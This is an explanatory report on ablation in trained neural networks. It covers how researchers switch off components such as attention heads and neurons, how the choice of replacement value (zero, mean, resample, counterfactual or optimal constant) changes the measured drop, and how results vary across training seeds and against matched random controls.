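# Removing Parts of a Trained Neural Network to Test Whether It Depends on Them, and Why the Answer Differs Between Training Runs

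## What ablation, dependence and a random seed mean

Ablation tests what one part of a neural network contributes to its performance. A researcher takes a trained network, switches off the part while the network runs, leaves every other weight unchanged, and measures how much worse the network does. The test takes little compute because the network isn't retrained. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that change something in it to identify causes. Ablation belongs to the second group and is about the simplest change one can make.

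Ablation results are easy to over-interpret. The same ablation can leave one network's accuracy unchanged and remove most of another's, even if the two networks had the same design, training data and accuracy beforehand. Researchers also use "ablation" for a quite different experiment.

### Weights, components and the residual stream

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses the same arithmetic to turn each input into an output. The intermediate numbers it computes, called activations, vary from input to input.

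Researchers usually ablate a component by replacing its activations with values that don't depend on the current input, often zero or the component's average output. The choice of value can change the result. Some researchers instead set the component's weights to zero, which blocks its signal in much the same way.

A component is any part of the network that can be switched off separately. The smallest that researchers commonly ablate is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have larger components. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a group of neurons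 that processes each position separately. A layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP block. Researchers also ablate directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

The number of components in a model depends heavily on the unit chosen. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models of roughly two to four billion weights. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the units were single MLP neurons.

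Transformer components do not feed one another in a simple chain. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it, each layer takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back in. The heads within a layer work in parallel and contribute separate terms. With $x_0$ for the initial token vector and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for the components' outputs, the stream at the end of the network is

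$$r = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n .$$

Ablating component $k$ replaces $o_k$ with some fixed value $v$:

$$r' = x_0 + o_1 + \dots + o_{k-1} + v + o'_{k+1} + \dots + o'_n .$$

The primes show that later components' outputs may change too, because their input comes from a stream that has changed. An ablation measures the combined effect of losing one term and any resulting changes in later ones. A transformer can keep working with a whole layer missing because the other terms in the sum still reach the output. In a plain chain of layers, zeroing one layer would cut off everything before it.

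### From brain lesions to artificial networks

The reasoning behind ablation comes from neurology. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023), in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, recount how single patients with brain damage, including Phineas Gage, Victor Leborgne and Henry Molaison, helped neurologists link social inhibition, speech production and memory to particular regions. A lesion can show that damage to a region causes a deficit, which is a stronger claim than brain imaging can support by showing that the region is active during a task. But Joutsa and colleagues note that even when damage to one structure is sufficient to impair a function, damage elsewhere may impair it too.

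Natural lesions are also poor experiments. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* lists several confounds, one of which is that a patient may have had small, unnoticed strokes beforehand. An artificial network avoids that problem because the experimenter chooses which part to remove, runs the same inputs with and without it, and restores it afterwards. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability, classes lesions and ablations as the same kind of intervention.

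The word "ablation" came into computing through Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), Newell's point was that engineers often do not know what each part of a system contributes, even when they built every part deliberately. In the 1980s researchers damaged early neural networks mainly to learn about networks in general. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that they found performance tended to decline gradually as damage grew, which is called graceful degradation.

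In an influential later study, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues set single units of trained image classifiers to zero and recorded the damage. They found that the units that respond strongly to one class of image, which look the most meaningful to an observer, are mostly not the most important. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. A unit's activity is thus a poor guide to its importance, which is the reason to test importance by ablation. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) explicitly drew the parallel with neuroscience and reported that specific parts of a network selectively represent certain features of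 the data.

### Two experiments under one name

Engineers who propose a new network design usually include a table of "ablations". They leave out a module, train the reduced design from the beginning, and report how much worse it performs. Hütten and colleagues observe that the aim is often to justify the module after the fact. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) noted that this kind of study, which changes the network's structure, was then the usual one in the literature, in contrast to practice in neuroscience. "Ablation" can also mean removing part of a network that has already been trained. Tian (2026) points out this double meaning in *Beyond receptive fields*. On one genomic task, the two procedures gave drops in performance that differed more than eightfold.

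In this report, "ablation" alone means removing a component from a network that has finished training. Training a new network that never has the component is called "training-time ablation". Some papers use one word for both. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained small simulated brain circuits with and without 40 special cells, and also switched those cells off in finished networks. Keskin uses "ablated" to describe networks in both experiments.

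DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images, shows why it matters whether a part is removed before or after training. When its designers trained a version without the encoder blocks (the first half of the transformer), average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points. From this and similar figures, Hütten and colleagues predicted that attention in the encoder would be the least sensitive of the parts they meant to ablate in the finished model, but it was the most sensitive. Zeroing a random half of its attention weights lowered a score of how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones by 39 points. The two drops are not comparable, because the scores and the removals both differ. The ranking likely reversed because a network can adapt its other parts to a missing encoder only while it is being trained.

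### Using a component, doing without it, learning without it

Readers of an ablation result tend to run together three questions:

- Does this trained network use the component?
- Could some network do the task without it?
- Would training have succeeded without it?

Ablation tests whether a trained network uses a part. Whether the network needed that part to learn is a separate question and can have a different answer, as it did in an experiment on rats. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, trained rats to produce precisely timed movements. Rats that lost their motor cortex after training performed the skill as before, but those that lost it before training never learned the skill.

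Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, then studied two pathways into the striatum, a deeper brain region. Silencing the neurons that connect motor cortex to it prevented rats from learning the skill but did not impair the skill once they had learned it. Silencing the neurons that connect the thalamus to it disrupted the skill even after the rats had mastered it. A lesion study done only on trained animals would not have revealed motor cortex's role in learning.

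An invented network makes the same separation with arithmetic. Its input $x$ is either +1 or −1, and its task is to report which. The input arrives by two redundant paths, P and Q, each of which carries $x$ perfectly. The paths have weights $p$ and $q$ and share a further weight $c$:

$$y = c\,(p\,x + q\,x).$$

A positive $y$ counts as the answer +1 and a negative $y$ as −1. If $y$ is zero, a coin toss decides the answer. Each small training step reduces the squared error by changing $c$ in proportion to $p + q$, and $p$ and $q$ in proportion to $c$. Training ends when $c(p+q) = 1$, which makes $y$ equal to $x$.

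Suppose two starting points differ only in $q$. Both have $c = 0$ and $p = 1$, but start A has $q = 0$ and start B has $q = -0.5$. After training, start A gives $y = 0.85x + 0.15x$ and start B gives $y = 1.10x - 0.10x$, where the first term comes through path P and the second through path Q. Both sums equal $x$, so the finished networks give identical outputs for every input. The next step is to set path P to zero in each finished network and, separately, to train each network from its own start without P.

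| | Start A | Start B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact network | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with P ablated | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy after training without P | 50% | 100% |

Network A does not depend on P for its accuracy, because the remaining $0.15x$ still has the right sign. But if it had been trained without P from the same starting values, it would have learned nothing, because $c$ and $q$ both start at zero, which makes every update zero. Network B depends on P completely, since what remains has the wrong sign, but it would have learned the task if it had been trained without P. In both cases, some network could do the task without P, such as one with $c = q = 1$.

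The answer to one of these questions sometimes settles another. If ablating a component doesn't reduce accuracy, the ablated network shows that a network can do the task without it. If ablation greatly reduces accuracy, a different network might still do the task without the component. A path may also be in use even if removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. In network A, removing either path alone has no effect on accuracy, but removing both reduces it to chance. Testing one element at a time, which *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* calls "single-element perturbation analysis", cannot detect this.

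### The drop

The quantity that ablation yields is the drop. For a network $f_s$ trained from seed $s$, and a component $k$,

$$D_s = M(f_s) - M(f_s^{\setminus k}),$$

where $f_s^{\setminus k}$ is the same network with $k$ ablated and $M$ is its performance on a fixed set of test examples. In the invented case $D_A$ is 0 and $D_B$ is 100 percentage points. If the measure is an error, where lower is better, one flips the sign so that a positive drop still means harm.

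A network depends on a component for a task, under a stated measure of success, when it does worse on that measure once the component's information is gone. The choice of measure can change the result. Ablating P in network A leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.73. Ablation can also improve a score. In DETR, ablating part of the attention in one decoder block raised the classification score by 1.3 points. Small drops may reflect changes in very few answers. Li and Subramani measured accuracy on 200 test examples per task, so each example is worth half a percentage point.

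### What a training seed fixes

Computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a given number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. The seed is only a label, and seeds 42 and 43 give sequences no more alike than those from any other two seeds.

A training seed normally fixes the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and any noise that the training method adds. Runs with the same seed can still produce slightly different networks, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator 24 times with identical seeds. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6%, but the quality score barely changed.

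The seed controls different things in different papers. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it set the initial weights and the dropout (the random silencing of neurons during training) but not the data order. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), it set both the initial weights and the data order in one experiment, and only the initial weights in the others. Morcos and colleagues compared 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in learning rate as well as initial weights and data order, so the differences among them don't come from the seed alone.

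Varying only the initial weights or only the data order may capture most of the variation in the overall training result. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone nearly matched the two together, though the ranking means little with only five runs per group. Behaviour on unfamiliar data is also sensitive to both, about equally in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). But an initialisation cannot be labelled good or bad in itself. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and found that a run's score did not predict how its initial weights would perform with another data order.

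Other seeds may control steps outside training, such as generating the test data, picking the examples for evaluation, or choosing random components to ablate for comparison. Keskin built the whole dataset under a single seed, 42, and varied the training seed separately. Changing these other seeds shows how precisely one has measured a given network, but only a new training seed produces a new network, which has its own drop in performance after ablation.

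This distinction matters in practice because researchers most readily vary the seeds that take little compute to vary. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 image generators and scored ten sets of images from each. The spread between networks was 3.2 times the spread between image sets from the same network, and more sampling from one network would not have revealed it. Hütten and colleagues used already-trained models and averaged over 100 random choices of which weights to zero at each level of damage. Their error bars therefore show how much the results depend on which weights are removed from those particular networks, and would not cover a DETR retrained from another seed.

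## What to put in place of the removed component

Every ablation requires choosing a replacement value, since even leaving a component's term out of the residual stream amounts to adding zero. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, notes that researchers often don't state their replacement value, performance measure, or reference distribution, which is the set of inputs that defines a typical activation.

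### Six replacement values

Let $o(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and let $f(x, v)$ be the network's output when $v$ replaces $o(x)$. The intact network is $f(x) = f(x, o(x))$, and the methods differ only in $v$. In the table, $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the reference distribution, $\pi(x)$ is an altered copy of $x$, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $L$ is a loss.

The last column shows each method used to ablate path P in network A from the previous section. The network computes $y = 0.85x + 0.15x$, where the two terms come from paths P and Q respectively. The inputs +1 and −1 are equally common. The altered copy flips the sign of $x$, and the noise has three times the standard deviation of P's output.

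| Method | Replacement value $v$ | Accuracy of network A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | 100% |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[o(X')]$ | 100% |
| Resample | $o(X')$ | 50% |
| Counterfactual | $o(\pi(x))$ | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | $o(x) + \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon \sim N(0, \Sigma)$ | 65% |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,L(f(X,a), f(X))$ | 100% |

The drop for one path in one network ranges from nothing to 100 percentage points.

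### Zero and mean

Zero ablation needs no data. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that in a transformer it amounts to deleting the component. The method assumes that later layers treat a zero as missing information. That is a fair assumption for a network trained with dropout, because its later layers received zeros during training. But dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, so retraining with dropout produces a different network from the one under study.

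In other networks, zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs. Suppose path P in network A carried $0.85x + 2$ and a later bias subtracted the 2, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Setting P to zero would then leave $0.15x - 2$, which is always negative. Accuracy would fall to 50%, even though the offset gives P no more information about $x$.

Mean ablation keeps such an offset in place. The researcher runs the network on a sample of inputs, averages the component's output, and uses that average in place of the real output on every input, so the component becomes a fixed bias. García-Carrasco and colleagues used both zero and mean ablation to shrink GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights. They tested its components one by one and removed those whose ablation barely changed the predictions. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, mean ablation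 let them remove a third of the weights (not counting those that encode and decode tokens) and keep 100% accuracy, with only two attention heads left. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about a fifth of the weights, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows that a component's mean output is the best constant replacement if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared error. If a later step is nonlinear, the mean can be a poor replacement. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never produces.

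This may be why Morcos and colleagues found the opposite of the GPT-2 result. In their CIFAR-10 networks, they ablated growing numbers of feature maps (grids of neurons that detect one pattern across an image). Setting the maps to their means hurt performance significantly more than setting them to zero. These networks used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so zero was a normal output when the pattern was absent. The mean, computed separately for each position in the map, would give later layers something like a faint trace of the pattern everywhere. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they warned that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically.

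A mean can also accidentally contain information about the prompt. Li and Janson averaged each component's output separately at each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt. They pooled all later positions, because only the longest prompts reach the last ones and a separate average there could identify the prompt.

### Values from other inputs, and noise

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen input $x'$. The component does produce such values, but they may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. In network A, when $x'$ has the opposite sign to $x$, the output becomes $-0.85x + 0.15x = -0.70x$, which is wrong. The result also depends on which input is drawn. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) handled this by drawing one value per attention head and using it in both conditions being compared.

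Resampling does less harm when the inputs are alike. Li and Janson found that it did fairly little harm on a task whose prompts all followed one template. It did much more when the prompts had several sentence structures, because a component's activation could be replaced with one computed for an unrelated word.

Counterfactual ablation avoids most of that mismatch. The researcher changes only the part of the input that matters for the task, runs the model on the altered copy, and uses the component's output from that run as the replacement. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The strike lasted from 1845 to 18" with a later year. Changing 1845 to 1801 makes almost every ending valid while leaving nearly all of the words unchanged. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses this kind of replacement in all its evaluations,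 partly because the components then take only values that they could really have.

Suitable pairs are often hard to construct. Adding the word "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so activations no longer line up. The choice of alteration also changes what the ablation tests. Li and Janson replaced the names in a prompt with unrelated names, whereas Li and Subramani swapped the roles of the two names so that the other name became the correct answer. A swap removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for a wrong one. The sign flip does the same in network A, which is why its accuracy falls to zero. A variant, counterfactual mean ablation, averages the component's output over many altered inputs.

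Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the activation. Causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores facts, adds noise to the vectors for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors' entries. Weak noise leaves most of the signal intact, while strong noise pushes activations far outside their usual range but still leaves some of the signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead replaced the activation with a random draw from a Gaussian with the same mean and spread, so nothing about the current input remains.

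### Harm by deletion and harm by spoofing

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation and added noise are partial, because the value still depends on the input and may carry useful information about it.

They then distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, while spoofing inserts false information. The false value may lead later layers to compute what they would for some other input, or it may clash with the remaining activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. To learn how much the network depends on a component's information, a researcher wants to measure the harm from deletion alone.

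Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the sensible output would be 50% for each label. The loss, measured against the intact output, would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the information about the true label, so the extra loss comes entirely from spoofing.

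Researchers often describe the second kind of spoofing more loosely, saying that an ablation is unreliable if it takes activations outside the range seen in training. Li and Janson argue that this standard is too crude for internal components. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurred in training. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers respond to them just as they would to the original. An ordinary value can still do great damage, as in the two-input classifier.

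### The optimal constant

Li and Janson's proposal starts from a question: how well could this network have done without the component's information, with everything else left unchanged? If one information-free replacement does less harm than another, the extra harm from the worse one cannot be due to the missing information. They therefore use the constant that does the least harm on average,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(f(X, a),\, f(X)\big).$$

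The loss gap $\Delta$ of an ablation is the average loss it causes, and $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$. The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Let $A$ be the replacement value of any total ablation, fixed or random. Because $A$ is independent of $X$, the average loss when $A$ happens to equal $a$ is simply $g(a)$. Averaging over the possible values of $A$ gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}},$$

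since an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it.

There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the search stops short of the true minimum, the measured gap is slightly too large.

The guarantee holds only for the loss that defines $a^*$. Li and Janson compare the ablated network's predictions with those of the intact network, not with the correct answers. A component therefore counts as important if removing it changes the predictions, even if accuracy does not fall. The methods can also rank differently when judged by the drop in accuracy. Suppose that 90% of network A's inputs are +1. The constant that minimises squared error for path P is then the path's mean output, 0.68. With that value in place,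 the network's output is always positive, and accuracy falls to 90%. Using zero instead gives a higher squared error but leaves accuracy at 100%.

### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to" with "Ann". They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately.

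| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much harm as substituting the best constant (optimal ablation), and mean ablation did three times as much. By the argument above, spoofing accounts for all of that excess. The methods also rank the components' importance differently. Optimal ablation's ranking correlates most strongly with the counterfactual ranking, and zero ablation's correlates least.

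However, counterfactual ablation is only a rough standard for comparison. Its gap is close to that of optimal ablation for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so a few components must account for most of the difference. These components probably carry the names, since the altered prompts make them supply the wrong ones.

The comparison dates from 2024 and covers one task in a very small model. Later tests of the optimal constant have not used much larger models. Mueller and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion weights, but found it too slow for their models with 2 and 8 billion weights. They used the constants in a fast approximate search for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task. On a score where 0 is best, optimal ablation did about as well as mean ablation on the indirect-object task (0.30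 against 0.29 in GPT-2, and 0.16 against 0.18 in Qwen). Counterfactual ablation scored better, at 0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.15 in Qwen, but the evaluation used counterfactual replacements, which favours it. The optimal constant therefore brought little benefit for finding circuits, though these results don't show whether the ninefold gap also appears in larger models.

### Zero against mean in larger models

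Zero and mean ablation often give similar results on larger models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between samples of test questions. Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits in their five models. The drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of individual neurons.

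One likely reason is that typical activations in many of these models are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured drops on grammar tests in seven models. In five of them, the average activation was about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in size, and the drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. So part of the disagreement that Li and Janson found between zero and mean may be specific to GPT-2. The high correlations are weaker evidence that the methods agree than they appear, because the paper describes the replacement as an average over all units in all layers, which can be near zero even if individual units have large means of opposite sign.

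The same caution applies to ablating weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights with zero or with averages. Using the average of a whole weight matrix gave nearly the same results as using zero, while using averages of single rows and columns gave results that differed more from those with zero.

The choice of replacement matters more when a researcher ablates nearly the whole network. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the circuit and replaced every other component. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. Zero ablation looks better for a reason unrelated to the circuit. It also removes components that normally lower the predicted answer's score, so that score can end up higher than in the intact model.

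Even if two replacement methods give the same drop in performance for one set of components, a search may pick different components under each. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some gradient-based techniques for finding important components do well when the test replaces removed components with counterfactual values, but much less well when it replaces them with zeros.

### The case of head L12H3

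A 2026 experiment on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B shows how much the results of zero and mean ablation can differ. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature 15289 became active when a word appeared for the second time. The experimenter looked for the attention head that activated this feature using 2,000 test sequences, each containing a pair of tokens A B and later a second A.

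Zero-ablating head 3 in layer 12 (L12H3) reduced the feature's activation by 57%. Mean-ablating the same head, using the mean over the same test sequences, increased the activation by 7%. One would conclude from the first result that L12H3 drives the feature, and from the second that it does not.

Both measurements can be correct. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a constant and a variation:

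$$o(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over the reference distribution. Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose the feature's average activation is 100 and $\mu$ supplies 57 of it. Zero ablation then leaves 43. Mean ablation leaves $\mu$ in place, so the activation stays near 100.

The mean ablation result rules out less than it appears to, because mean ablation could hardly have shown a large fall here. The variations $\delta(x)$ average to zero by definition, so if the feature responded linearly to the head, removing them would not change its average activation over the same inputs and positions. The 7% rise must come from nonlinear steps or from differences between positions.

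Every test sequence contained a repetition, so there are two possible explanations for the constant that mean ablation preserves. L12H3 may signal "this token has occurred before" on all of these sequences, which would make that signal part of $\mu$. Or the head may add the same constant to any text, repeated or not, in which case it has no special link to repetition. Taking the mean over sequences without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. Zero ablation cannot do so, because it removes the constant in either case.

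The experimenter repeated part of the work with three random seeds for the sparse autoencoder, keeping Gemma-2-2B the same. Ablating the 50 features most closely tied to repetition lowered accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points in the three runs. The spread shows how much the result depends on the autoencoder. The experiment did not test whether a Gemma trained from another seed would have a head like L12H3.

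### Whether the optimal constant understates dependence

The optimal constant gives a lower gap than any other total ablation, so it may understate how much the network depends on the component. Li and Janson concede that, because the constant is fitted to the task, it might activate a mechanism that the intact network did not use for that task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But such mechanisms do exist. The MambaVision paper cites a demonstration that replacing part of an activation can change behaviour through a normally dormant pathway, and some transformers have backup components that compensate for an ablated one.

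A fitted constant can also favour common answers. In the version of network A with 90% positive inputs, the constant that minimises squared error shifts every output towards +1. The effect is probably small for a single head, but it could grow when a researcher fits constants for many components at once, as Li and Janson did when they searched for circuits in GPT-2 small. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections intact, optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual values, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampled values. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods suggested, but some of the improvement may come from the fitted constants instead. They limited that risk by fitting one constant per component, because they thought that fitting one per connection might add to the model's computing capacity.

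The optimal constant can also overstate a component's importance. If every value the component can take conveys specific information about the input, no constant is neutral, and even the best one does some harm by spoofing, which means giving the rest of the network false information.

How lenient a test should be depends on the claim. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Li and Janson. It divides a model's weight matrices into small parts and labels some of them unnecessary for a given input. It then scales those parts by factors between 0 and 1, including combinations chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. To pass, the model must give the same output however far those parts are scaled down. This is much stricter than requiring the model to work without their information when a well-chosen constant replaces them.

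### What the choice means for a claim of dependence

Dependence on a component's information is easier to rule out than to establish. If any total ablation barely hurts performance, the network does not need that information, because optimal ablation would hurt performance no more. A single zero ablation can therefore rule out dependence for the measure and inputs tested, although the reason may be that a redundant path supplies the same information. A small effect under counterfactual ablation or added noise is weaker evidence, because some of the component's information may remain.

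A large optimal gap is much better evidence of dependence than a large loss under zero, mean or resample ablation. No constant could make up for the component in the first case, while spoofing may have caused most of the loss in the second. Where fitting constants takes too much computing, a researcher can at least report both zero and mean ablation, state which inputs the mean was computed over, and use the same replacement rule in the matched random control. A large drop in performance under zero ablation but a small one under mean ablation suggests that the network needs the component's constant contribution more than its information about each input.

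The replacement value matters even more in comparisons between training seeds. Network A and its variant with an offset of 2 in path P compute the same function, and P carries the same information in both. Their training error is therefore the same, and two seeds could easily end up with different offsets. Zero ablation of P causes a drop of 0 in one network and 50 percentage points in the other. If the researcher instead replaces P with its mean, computed separately in each network, the drop is 0 in both.

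## Telling dependence apart from general damage

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so a drop in performance needs to be compared with the drop from removing other parts. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing the attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, left it with a perplexity of 625. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and at 625 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 625 equally likely tokens. Removing the same number of randomly chosen layers gave a mean perplexity of 41,154, so the 625 alone is not strong evidence that the model depends especially on attention. The random results varied widely because some draws included critical early layers.

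### The matched random control

The usual comparison is a matched random control, which a researcher runs as follows:

1. Ablate the target components and record the drop.
2. List the network's other components of the same types.
3. Draw a random set from the list, with as many components of each type as the target.
4. Restore the network, ablate the random set with the same replacement rule, and record the drop on the same test examples.
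5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new draws, and compare the target's drop with the whole set of control drops.

Li and Subramani turn the comparison into a score, which they call necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control}) - \text{acc}(\text{target})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

Here acc(control) and acc(target) are the accuracies after each ablation. If the intact network scores 80%, and accuracy is 30% after the target ablation and 70% after the control ablation, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. A necessity of zero means the target ablation did no more harm than the random control.

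### Necessary for one task or for every task

Removing a circuit can do far more damage than removing a random set of parts simply because the model needs that circuit for everything. To check for this, Li and Subramani also ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. They tested their five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

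To build each task's circuit, they used a fast gradient-based method to score all components on each of 1,000 examples. They kept the top 10% for each example, and the circuit included every component kept for at least half of the examples. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on other examples. They repeated this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and with components defined either as attention heads and MLP blocks or as single MLP neurons.

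Let $D_A(C_B)$ be the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap is the drop from the task's own circuit minus the average drop from the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A = D_A(C_A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} D_A(C_B).$$

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
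| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Median share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied across examples, and only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

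The models differed in ways that the averages don't show. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contained about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no heads. The two remaining blocks were too few for a control of the same number and type, so the necessity score is hard to interpret. The small specificity gap is also unsurprising, since circuits that contain nearly every MLP block must have similar effects. The Llama and Qwen models give better evidence because their EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared only about half of their components, yet the specificity gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Under RelP, the average gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

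Indirect object identification was an exception to the neuron result, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further test on Gemma 2 2B, in which Li and Subramani ablated sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, suggests why. Removing the 256 features common to most examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. Ablating only what the examples have in common can therefore miss components that the model depends on.

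### Why one random draw may mislead

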